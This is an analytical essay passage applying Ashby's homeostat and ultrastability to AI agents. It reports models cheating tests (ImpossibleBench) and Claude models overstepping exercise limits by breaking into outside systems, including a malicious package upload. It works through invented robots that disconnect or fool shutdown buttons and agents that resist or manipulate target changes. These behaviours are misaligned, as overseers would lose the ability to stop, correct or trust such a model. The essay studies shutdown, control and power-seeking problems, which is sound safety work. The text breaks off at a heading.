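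On either explanation, the target did not work as an essential variable. For a while the models corrected small deviations, as an inner loop does. When that stopped working, the growing error did not trigger a change of method, and they usually failed to recover. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But it shows that a model can understand a target and keep to it for dozens of steps without responding reliably when it misses the target.

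### Drift in long tasks

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) studied it in a simulated stock market where making profits conflicted with reducing emissions. All the agents drifted when pressured towards the competing goal, and they drifted more after working longer on an intermediate goal. They drifted in both directions, so they were not simply returning to a goal they already preferred. Instructions to ignore competing objectives reduced the drift much more than a plain statement of the goal did.

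*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the whole task. In one example, an agent assigned to verify answers keeps rejecting those that other agents have found, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. The verifier is like a critical state placed so close to normal values that the system abandons behaviour that works.

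Wang and colleagues call goal drift a direct analogue of homeostatic failure, but the analogy may not hold for a plain language-model agent. An overheating body has sensors and responses that have failed to cope, whereas the agent may have no part that compares its current activity with its original task, and so no regulation that could fail. The monitors and repeated instructions that Wang and colleagues recommend would add this comparison. On present evidence, the closest things to essential variables in language-model agents, such as test results and monitored goals, belong to the software around the model.

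*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in the conversations it analysed, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. It proposes that the forces adding drift come to balance the forces removing it. For example, if each turn adds one unit of drift and a tenth of the existing drift fades, the total settles at ten units. If reminders halve the amount added, it settles at five.

### Ways of detecting a goal

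An observer who pushed this drift up to 15 units would see it return to 10, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to drift by that amount. Recovery from a disturbance is therefore weak evidence of a goal on its own. Recovery can still distinguish a thermostat from a homeostat, because only the homeostat can also recover when someone reverses a connection.

For a language-model agent, the most informative disturbance is one that separates two possible goals. ImpossibleBench did this by altering tests so that an agent could not both pass them and follow the specification. On the software tasks with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed the tests in 76% of cases, so passing was the more robust outcome. On the contradictory puzzles, strict instructions made following the specification the more robust outcome, so the goal this test reveals belongs to the model and its instructions together.

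An agent may also fail after a disturbance because it lacks the ability to cope, so Arghal and colleagues first tested their maze agent's basic abilities. They also trained small programs to read the agent's picture of the maze and its planned moves from its internal activity. Their readings can distinguish a poor move based on an accurate picture from a sensible move based on a mistaken one.

A thermostat scores 0.69 per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if it always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the same score.

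A goal that permits a range of values lowers the score. Suppose a controller has to keep a room between 18°C and 22°C, and in nine decisions out of ten the room will stay within that range whatever the controller does. The goal then predicts only the tenth decision, so the average score falls to about 0.07 even if the controller never fails. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world, where the score of an agent that always reached its goal went down as they enlarged the goal from one square to four. When they searched instead for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal. An observer could also infer too narrow a goal for the homeostat. Its magnets usually come to rest near the centre, which suggests a goal of zero deflection, but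 its switches respond only at 45 degrees.

The homeostat's score also depends on what counts as a decision. Its limits predict very well whether a switch will move, but the machine would score about zero on which setting comes next, because Ashby took those values from a table of random numbers.

With a language model, one has to choose the outcome carefully. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own output, for much the same reason that Shah could write a utility function for a twitching robot. An outcome such as "the tests pass" avoids this, but calculating the score then requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for a large task.

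Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They test the model's abilities on subtasks, then compare the results with what it does in a longer task that needs the same abilities. A model that checks facts carefully when that is its whole task, but guesses them during a longer one, would score lower for goal-directedness. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, especially in gathering information.

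A thermostat would do perfectly on such a test, even on a night too cold for its heater to keep the room at 20°C, because it would still be using the only ability it has. The homeostat's result would depend on the goal assigned to it. It uses its abilities fully if the goal is to keep the magnets within 45 degrees, but poorly if the goal is to find the steadiest of its 390,625 combinations, because it stops at the first one that works.

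The same ambiguity affects language models. An agent that cheats on a test may be using all its abilities to pass the test instead of to meet the specification. An agent that stops looking for information may be neglecting its goal, or it may have found an answer that meets its own threshold. A low score doesn't distinguish these cases, although an agent that stops at its own threshold is doing what an ultrastable system does by design.

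## Whether limits in place of maxima reduce the pursuit of power

An agent that stops at its own threshold leaves some of its abilities unused, which is reassuring if we worry that it would use them to gain power. Pihlakas made the hopeful case in the January 2025 essay on homeostasis and AI alignment. Many accounts of dangerous AI involve a machine that maximizes one quantity forever, such as the number of paperclips. Animals rarely behave like this. They need enough food, water, warmth and rest, and too much of most of these harms them.

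### The case for bounded goals

Pihlakas proposes giving an AI system several targets at once and penalizing the square of each deviation:

reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of target *i*. Suppose there are two targets with equal weights. An agent that is 10 units off one target and exactly on the other gets a penalty of 100, while an agent that is 5 units off both gets only 50. It usually pays to correct the largest error first, and overshooting one target never makes up for neglecting another. Pihlakas argues that this discourages extreme behaviour, because a huge effort towards one target pulls the agent away from the rest. Once it has met all its targets it can rest. If its task was to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and stops.

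Some of the targets can concern safety, such as leaving the surroundings unchanged. Pihlakas thinks even these need limits, because an agent that had to be completely certain of its own safety might use enormous resources to check it. Money and protection against future risks have no natural upper limit, so Pihlakas suggests counting each further unit for less than the one before.

The small language models in BioBlue did not reliably keep to two such targets, but whether an agent that did would be safe is a separate question.

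### A fortress around the paperclips

A reader of the essay objected by describing an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing else. Such an agent can never be certain that the bin will keep holding 100, so it can always gain a little from a stronger wall around it. Its designers might make it lazy by penalizing every action, so that it wouldn't build a fortress for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its program there without the laziness, and let the copy build the fortress. Having several targets doesn't obviously prevent this, because the agent can attend to its other needs while the copy works.

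Squared penalties strengthen the first part of this objection. The average of a squared deviation equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, so an agent can lower its expected penalty by making the outcome more predictable. If there is a 1% chance that a thief takes all 100 paperclips, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the same as if the agent were certain to end up 10 paperclips short.

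The agent's other targets can limit how much protection it seeks. Suppose it also has a target for energy use. One guard cuts the risk of theft to 0.1% but puts the agent 5 units over its energy target, so the expected penalty falls from 100 to 10 + 25 = 35. A stronger guard cuts the risk to 0.01% but puts the agent 10 units over, for a total of 1 + 100 = 101. The agent therefore chooses the weaker guard. But if a helper with its own power supply does the guarding, the agent's energy use stays on target. The energy target then no longer limits protection, and the agent can use the stronger guard for a total penalty of 1.

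Pihlakas accepts that an agent might build such a helper, and presents homeostasis as one of several necessary properties. But Pihlakas argues that the main agent is responsible for what the helper does. A properly designed helper would also respect the main agent's other targets, and would stop strengthening the walls once further strengthening brought little benefit. Somebody who asks for 100 paperclips usually comes to collect them, so the agent doesn't need to keep the number at 100 forever.

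The last of these replies is the most convincing. If the goal ends on delivery, the agent has no reason to guard an empty bin. It can still gain from making the delivery more certain, but only for days rather than indefinitely. The reply about responsibility is a sound requirement for designers. If they count the helper's energy as the agent's own, the energy counted for the stronger guard is 101 again, and the agent rejects it. But an agent with bounded targets would not necessarily count this way unless somebody made it, and its designers would have to think of every resource a helper might use. Pihlakas describes how a good helper should behave, which does not address the objection about which helper the agent has a reason to build.

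### Three agents with the same limits

The way an agent treats its limits matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three warehouse robots must each keep their battery charge within the same limits. They share a charger with other machines, and each day a robot has a 1% chance of not reaching it in time and leaving the limits. A robot that takes no extra precautions has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of staying within the limits for 100 days in a row. A robot that reserves a second charger for itself cuts the daily risk to 0.1%, which raises this chance to 90%. One that locks itself in a room with ten chargers cuts the daily risk to 0.01% and raises the chance to 99%.

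The first robot maximizes its chance of staying inside for 100 days. It takes the locked room and then looks for an even safer option. Each tenfold cut in risk adds less to that chance than the one before (54 percentage points, then 8.5, then 0.9), but the gain never falls to zero. The robot stops only when more control is impossible or would mean giving up something else it values.

The second robot is a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of staying within its limits. It can stop at the second charger, which just meets this threshold. But the locked room also meets it, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't require the robot to choose the more modest plan. The threshold is also harder to meet over a longer period. A 90% chance of staying within the limits for 10,000 days requires a daily risk of about 0.001%, which is lower than even the locked room provides.

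The third robot is ultrastable. It does nothing about the risk until its charge reaches a critical state, and then its settings jump to new values until some behaviour restores the charge. It might wait beside the charger or block the door so that no other machine can get in. It keeps whichever works first, with no preference for or against taking resources.

In the long run, the ultrastable robot may spend most of its time holding resources it has taken. Suppose nine searches in ten end in modest behaviour that has a 1% chance of ending each day, and so lasts 100 days on average. The tenth ends with the robot occupying the room, which has a 0.01% chance of ending each day and so lasts 10,000 days on average. An average search leads to 90 days of modest behaviour and 1,000 days in the room, so the robot spends about 92% of its time in the room, not counting time spent searching. This happens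 without the robot aiming at control, because behaviour that gives it control is harder to disrupt.

Some protection remains, because a blind search is unlikely to find a complicated way of taking resources. If a takeover needs ten particular steps and each has a one in ten chance of occurring at random, the robot would need about ten billion attempts. This protection disappears if a language model chooses the next attempt, because the search is then no longer blind.

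### Requisite variety

The robots benefit from extra chargers for a reason that applies to regulators in general. Ashby set it out in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different possibilities. The environment produces one of several disturbances, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. In the table, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator makes the same response to them. Then

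number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a regulator faces 12 disturbances and has 3 responses, and each response produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance. The regulator can then steer at most 3 disturbances to the same outcome, so the 12 disturbances lead to at least 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs 12 responses, but if its limits allow 4 outcomes, 3 responses may be enough.

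Wide limits therefore reduce a regulator's need for options, which supports Pihlakas. But a regulator with limits still needs more responses as disturbances become more varied, unless it can remove some disturbances at their source, as the fortress and the locked room do.

The law gives the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, but it does not imply that the regulator will look for more. Ashby built the homeostat's many combinations of settings into it, and nothing in the machine registered how many there were. An agent that can plan, however, could work out that it will face disturbances it can't yet handle and start collecting options before anything goes wrong.

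### The power-seeking theorems

Requisite variety explains why options help an agent with one goal to cope with many disturbances. A theorem from Alexander Turner, who also worked on shard theory, concerns agents with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper published in its conference version in 2021, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

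power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R* is a reward function, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward an agent can get from *s*, and the average runs over many reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward forever, which averages ½, so its power is ½. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one. The larger of the two rewards averages ⅔, so its power is ⅔. An agent with nine states to choose from has a power of 0.9.

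Turner and colleagues used a counting argument to prove that, in certain environments, optimal behaviour leads towards more power for most reward functions. Suppose going left leads to one possible final state and going right leads to two. If a reward function makes left best, swapping the left state's reward with that of either state on the right makes right best. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left. Shutdown often resembles going left, because it leaves an agent with only one future.

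The theorem applies only if the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and its policy is optimal. The larger set of options also has to contain a copy of the smaller one. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the rewards among the states, with every rearrangement counting equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. The power can also be slight, such as avoiding a ghost for one more moment in the video game Pac-Man.

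### Whether the theorems cover satisficers and blind search

Turner soon dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) requires only that the agent can be redirected by changing some parameter, such as its utility function. An agent is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if rearranging the parameter turns every case where the agent favours A into one where it favours B. If there are *n* separate ways to do this, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A.

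In the Pac-Man example, the game can end with death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death has utility 10, and fruit in the other four.

The result covers satisficers. Suppose an agent accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3 and picks at random among those it accepts. If death has a utility of 0, which happens in two cases out of six, the agent always gets fruit. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so the agent is equally likely to get either. It therefore sometimes favours survival but never death. The result also covers agents that minimize utility, and agents that draw several outcomes at random and keep the best.

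Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer, the satisficer and an agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random all survive two times in three. Any rule that depends only on the utilities must give this average, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The theorem therefore reflects how many outcomes require staying alive, so it can't show whether a satisficer is safer than a maximizer.

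Maximizers and satisficers do differ for a particular goal. If death is worth 0, the apple 5 and the cherry 10, the maximizer always takes the cherry, while the satisficer takes either fruit. A satisficer often has several acceptable options, and some may involve less power than others. Limits let designers add a rule for choosing among these options, but don't supply one.

Turner and Tadepalli are not concerned with ultrastable systems, but their theorem fits one kind of blind search. A system that draws outcomes at random until one is acceptable is equally likely to end at any acceptable outcome, so it behaves exactly like their satisficer. The homeostat, however, draws settings at random rather than outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note a similar difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If a thousand settings left a robot going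 in circles and only one took it to a second charger, a random draw of settings would be far more likely to leave it circling.

They show why this matters with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts in one room of a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so an agent that could bring about any final screen would leave the room for most reward functions. An early learning program, DQN, explored too poorly to get out, so changing the reward could not send it elsewhere. A later program, Go-Explore, explored well enough that changing the reward probably would.

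Like DQN, a weak blind search can't reach most of the outcomes that the theorem counts, so the theorem applies to an ultrastable system only if its search can bring about those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. If so, replacing Ashby's random numbers with a capable planner could make the system seek power even if its limits stayed the same.

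### Quantilizers and aspirations

Other designs try to make an agent choose moderately as well as stop early. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as plans people might use. It ranks them by utility and picks at random from the best fraction. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and the highest-ranked one involves seizing every charger in the building, a maximizer always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that draws from the best 10% picks it one time in 100.

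Quantilizing helps only if dangerous plans are rare in the distribution the quantilizer starts from, and a quantilizer that makes many choices in a row may still pick one eventually. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. It doesn't directly apply to one that starts from human plans, but the safety of such a quantilizer comes mainly from the human plans themselves.

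An aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. A satisficer that needs at least four apples can bring home four thousand, but an agent with an aspiration of four has to average four. If the market sells apples in packs of three, the agent can buy one pack with probability ⅔ and two packs with probability ⅓, for an expected 3 × ⅔ + 6 × ⅓ = 4 apples.

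An agent can reach the right average and still cause a disaster. If told to restore the Earth's average temperature, it could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the correct expected value. Designers of such agents therefore add criteria for choosing among the policies that meet the target, such as a preference for predictable results and small changes to the world. These criteria can rule out dangerous policies because a wide range of policies can usually meet the target, whereas a maximizer usually has only one best policy or a few that are nearly equivalent. But this approach requires engineers to write the decision rule themselves, so it can't simply be added to a large network that has learned its own way of deciding.

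### Whether language models have the motive and the means

Heylighen argues that language models have no reason to seek power in the first place. Living things have to keep taking in energy and repairing themselves, and natural selection favoured those that competed successfully for resources. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If its electricity failed, it would stop without doing anything to restore the supply. Developers also select models for being useful to people, which makes them more likely to flatter users than to dominate them. (A homeostatic robot with survival as a built-in goal is different.)

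This is a good reason not to expect a language model to seek power for its own sake, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that. The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

One of Heylighen's two answers to this is that a language model produces intermediate steps that seem plausible in the context, given everything it has learned from human writing. It doesn't produce a step just because that step would serve the final goal. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

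The other answer concerns computing power. Heylighen argues that an agent trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, power cuts, nesting birds and countless other things. Its solutions would also interfere with each other. For example, metal parts keep out termites but can rust. Heylighen concludes that no agent could achieve such a goal, however intelligent.

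An agent rarely needs to eliminate every obstacle. It can deal with the one currently in its way, then the next. By doing this repeatedly, it could gain a dangerous amount of access without ever calculating how best to gain power.

### Evidence from 2026

Some incidents in security tests are relevant to both of Heylighen's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

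The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. To upload a software package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use login details for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found another way to get an address. It then uploaded a malicious package to a public repository and used login details from a computer that had installed the package to enter a security company's database. The model sought money, accounts and access as means to a narrow end, as instrumental convergence predicts. It dealt with obstacles as they came up, so it didn't need a list of every possible one.

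Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. It blames the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. This supports Heylighen's claim that language models have no drive of their own towards power. Anthropic also reports that in the rare problem actions its monitoring found in a later model, Mythos 5.1, the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing any independent goal.

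The incidents count against Heylighen's expectation that learned values will filter out harmful steps. A defender could reply that the exercises instructed the models to attack something, which made further attacks plausible steps. This is reasonable, and Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it means that the filter depends on what situation the model thinks it is in, and the models misjudged their situation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to a different kind of clue, attacking much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

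The exercises also gave a model only one acceptable state in which to stop, which was having found the secret, and this matters in Ashby's theory. In one of the four cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others, so the inability to stop may not have been the cause. But the case fits the pattern in ImpossibleBench, where some models cheated far less once they could end a run by asking for human help. A bounded goal makes an agent stop only if the agent can reach the bound or has some other permitted way to finish. When an honest solution is impossible, an agent with a modest goal may keep searching and take more and more access.

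Newer models have taken fewer harmful actions in tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further improvement in controlled tests, in which Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 less prone to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that an agent is not supposed to leave.

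A sandbox limits the means an agent may use, whereas an essential variable limits the results it has to achieve. The second robot's 90% threshold, for example, doesn't rule out taking another machine's charger. The improvement suggests that developers can make models respect limits on means more reliably, whether or not the models' goals are bounded. However, in the simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the models were right, Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply to real systems.

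## Whether an ultrastable agent accepts correction

When an agent tries to obtain money, accounts and other people's computers, as Claude Mythos 5 did, its operators will want to stop it or give it a different goal. Ashby describes one arrangement in which a single adjustment changes an ultrastable system's goal, and the system does nothing to prevent it.

### Changing the link changes the goal

Ashby imagines an ultrastable system that acts on an outside quantity *a* and receives input that depends on *a* through a link. The critical states are at 0 and 10, so the system keeps a way of behaving only if it holds the input between these values. If the link transmits 5*a* − 20, the input is 0 when *a* is 4 and 10 when *a* is 6, so the system ends up holding *a* within one unit of 5. If someone changes the link to transmit 5*a* + 5, the input stays between 0 and 10 only while *a* is between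 −1 and 1, so the system ends up holding *a* near 0.

Whoever sets the constant in the link therefore sets the goal. Ashby's more practical example is a machine that seeks bright light and receives it through a coloured filter. With a red filter, green light counts as darkness, so the machine goes to red places and avoids green ones. With a green filter, it does the reverse. Ashby thinks a sex hormone may work similarly. A simple switch between two hormone levels could turn one elaborate kind of behaviour into another, because the complexity lies in the nervous system, not the hormone.

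The system has no mechanism for preserving the old goal. When the link changes, *a* is still near 5, so the input jumps to 30, far beyond the critical state. The settings then change until some behaviour brings *a* down to about 0. Nothing had gone wrong before the link changed, so nothing prompted the system to act. It does not predict that it will be changed, and it keeps no record of the value 5 to return to. It adapts to the new link as the homeostat adapted to the glass fibre.

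A small change need not start a search. Suppose the system has settled on behaviour that works like a thermostat, always moving *a* in the direction that brings the input towards 5. If someone changes the constant from −20 to −17, the input rises from 5 to 8, which is still within the limits. The inner loop then lowers *a* to 4.4, which returns the input to 5. An operator could repeat such steps until *a* reached 0 without causing a jump.

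All this depends on the system being unable to change the link. If one of its possible behaviours switched the link back, the input would also return to within its limits, and the search could stop there with *a* still near 5. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar condition in reinforcement learning, where methods for making agents accept human changes to their actions treat those changes as internal to the agent rather than imposed by its environment.

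### A search that ends with a disconnected button

An operator's correction can also reach the system as a disturbance. In an invented example of what may follow, a robot has a button that pushes one of its essential variables outside the limits. The robot has four equally likely ways of behaving. Three leave the button working, and the fourth happens to pull its wire loose. Each time the operator presses a working button, the robot drops its current behaviour and draws another at random. Under the fourth behaviour the press has no effect, so the robot keeps that behaviour, which it reaches after four tries on average.

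The search has produced resistance to correction, although the robot never intended to resist and no part of it represents the button. Frequent correction makes this outcome more likely. If the robot starts with one of the three harmless behaviours, the chance that its button still works after ten presses is only about 6%. If just one behaviour in a thousand disconnected the button, that chance would be 99%.

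In practice an operator would press the button only when the robot did something wrong. Suppose the operator wants one of the three harmless behaviours, and the fourth both does the wrong job and disconnects the button. The operator leaves the wanted behaviour alone, and pressing the button has no effect on the fourth, so the search can end at either. Since these two are equally likely, half of all searches end with the right behaviour and half with a robot that no longer responds to the button. Ashby's training of the homeostat had the same weakness in principle, since a setting that held the magnet still against the push he used as punishment would have persisted just as an obedient one would.

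The nearest published argument is about reinforcement learning. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, cites a 2016 argument by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that an interrupted learner may learn to disable the red button. The learner would disable it because it had earned more reward without interruptions, whereas the ultrastable robot stops changing once presses no longer affect it.

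Training could produce the same result in a language-model agent. Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and earns 1 each time it finishes. Operators interrupt six attempts, which earn 0. The agent finishes the other two, one because nobody pressed the button and one because it disabled the button. The average reward is 0.25, so a training program that compares each attempt with the average reinforces both equally. If engineers left out the interrupted attempts, the remaining two would have equal rewards and the program would reinforce neither. But if a third attempt had run uninterrupted and failed, the program would again reinforce disabling the button along with ordinary success.

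The operator could instead reverse the arrangement, so that obeying keeps the essential variable within its limits. For example, a sensor might check for movement after each press, and the equipment might push the variable out of bounds if the robot is still moving. Because the search responds only to the sensor, the robot will keep its behaviour whether it stops, covers the sensor, or goes on working where the sensor can't detect it. If these three behaviours are equally likely, two searches in three end in false obedience.

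A designer might also make the button's connection an essential variable by sending a test signal through the wire and treating its loss as a failure. The robot would then abandon the disconnecting behaviour too. But a press would still end each of the other three behaviours, so with repeated presses the robot would keep searching until it happened to break the wire and imitate the signal.

A better remedy is to ensure that pressing the button does not move any essential variable. Presses then won't drive the robot to disconnect the button, but it may still start with a behaviour that does so, and nothing will prompt it to repair the wire. A switch that only cuts the power can still affect an essential variable. If the battery runs down while the robot is off, the robot will start up past a critical state and begin to search for a new behaviour.

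### Whether a satisfied agent minds interruption

Pihlakas is more hopeful, and expects an agent with bounded goals to have little reason to resist new ones once it has met its present targets. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* adds that such an agent gains little from long-range plans based on targets that may change. When a person does change a target, the agent has a new but limited task. Pihlakas also says that "be agreeable" could be one of the targets, which would act as a partial off switch but still let the agent offer a few honest counterarguments.

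An ultrastable agent that can't plan does nothing to prevent a future interruption while its essential variables are within their limits. However, the interruption may itself push a variable out of its limits. The agent then searches for new behaviour, and the search can end with behaviour that blocks the next interruption.

Whether an agent that can plan accepts correction depends less on its present satisfaction than on how it values the future. Suppose a heating agent holds a room at its target of 20°C and foresees that the owner will lower the target to 15°C for ten hours. Its penalty each hour is the square of the deviation from the target. If it judges the future by its present target, ten hours at 15°C will bring a total penalty of 10 × 25 = 250. If blocking the change brings a penalty of only 1, the agent has a strong reason to resist, even though it is satisfied now.

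The agent could instead judge each hour by the target that applies at the time. The change then adds at most about 25 to its penalty, while the room cools. This gives the agent a much weaker reason to resist, but blocking the change would still add less to its penalty. The agent also has a reason to influence the owner. If a weak heater can get the room only to 18°C, the agent incurs a penalty of 4 every hour, which it could avoid by persuading the owner to choose 18°C as the target. A target for agreeableness would help only if resisting or manipulating the owner added more to the agent's penalty than it removed.

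Pihlakas's essay lists changing targets among its open challenges, and says an agent should not resist, reverse or cause such changes. It gives general principles, but the details still need to be worked out and tested. So bounded goals lower the stakes of a correction but leave open whether the agent will accept it.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares these preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person and which most people today can satisfy cheaply. But almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do so. A homeostatic agent may likewise accept correction as long as it doesn't threaten whatever keeps the agent satisfied.

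### The shutdown problem

Most formal work on correction assumes an agent that plans. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple case in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers need to combine a utility function for ordinary work with one that rewards shutting down. The combined function should make the agent shut down if they press the button and do its ordinary work otherwise, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. It should also make the agent ensure that any new agents it builds obey shutdown commands.

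The obvious combination uses the ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if *c* is too low, and to cause it if *c* is too high. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + *c*/2 on average. If the agent can rule out a press by giving up 1 unit of utility, it expects 9, which is better whenever *c* is below 8. If it can make the press certain, it gets *c*, which is better whenever *c* is above 10. Only values between 8 and 10 are safe, and this range shrinks as the agent has to give up less utility to prevent the press.

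A high value of *c* is dangerous because an agent that can't press its own button might do harm to make people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Their designers would put up barriers to shutdown and remove them once the agent completed a useful task. The proposal works only if completing the task is an easier way for the agent to get shut down than alarming the operators.

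Another approach, called utility indifference, adjusts the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press, and that it won't accept any loss in its ordinary work to make a press more or less likely. But before the press, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands.

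The indifferent agent also has a strange incentive to cause button presses after bad news. In the paper's example, a coin toss will give the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails, leaving it unpressed only on heads. Because the agent values a plan by what happens when the button isn't pressed, it values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

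Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. Ultrastable systems do abandon it, though the paper doesn't discuss them. An ultrastable agent without forecasts can't accept a loss now to prevent a later press of the shutdown button, and has no reason to build the arm. But it is no better at preserving the means of shutdown. If a random change of settings breaks the wire to a button that nobody has pressed for a year, nothing goes wrong, so the agent keeps the new settings.

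### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more generally that, roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. This follows from six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. A second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. For example, an agent might be able to discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is on offer, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. A third theorem shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button later.

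Thornley uses the conditions to look for solutions, since an agent guaranteed to leave its button alone must violate at least one of them. Giving up foresight seems unpromising to Thornley because it's hard to see how an agent without it could be useful. An ultrastable system is a partial counterexample, since it can restore its stability without foresight. But the robot that disconnected its button also had no foresight, so lacking it doesn't make an agent safe. Thornley considers the game-playing program MuZero easy to shut down because it doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to stop them. The robot didn't know this either, but one of its behaviours could stop them.

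*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead drops the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In practice, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would then have no reason to give up any paperclips to delay shutdown.

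*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which tests the idea, gives an example of how the agent should choose. A model has to write a speech, which will score 4 if the model is shut down early and 9 if it is shut down later. The chance of an early shutdown is 60%, and the chance of a later one is 40%. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. A maximizer would do this because it raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5. An agent that satisfies Thornley's condition would not, because the speech would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

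To instil this attitude, the researchers gave models less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The training cut the average probability of accepting a loss to influence shutdown from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small language models. These reductions are substantial, but Thornley's condition requires a probability of zero. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown rather than facing an actual shutdown.

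Thornley's proposal removes an agent's preferences about when it is shut down, which would otherwise give it an incentive to resist. The homeostat similarly has no preference between its stable settings, but this doesn't stop it from disabling a button that works by making settings unstable.

### Ranking obedience above the task

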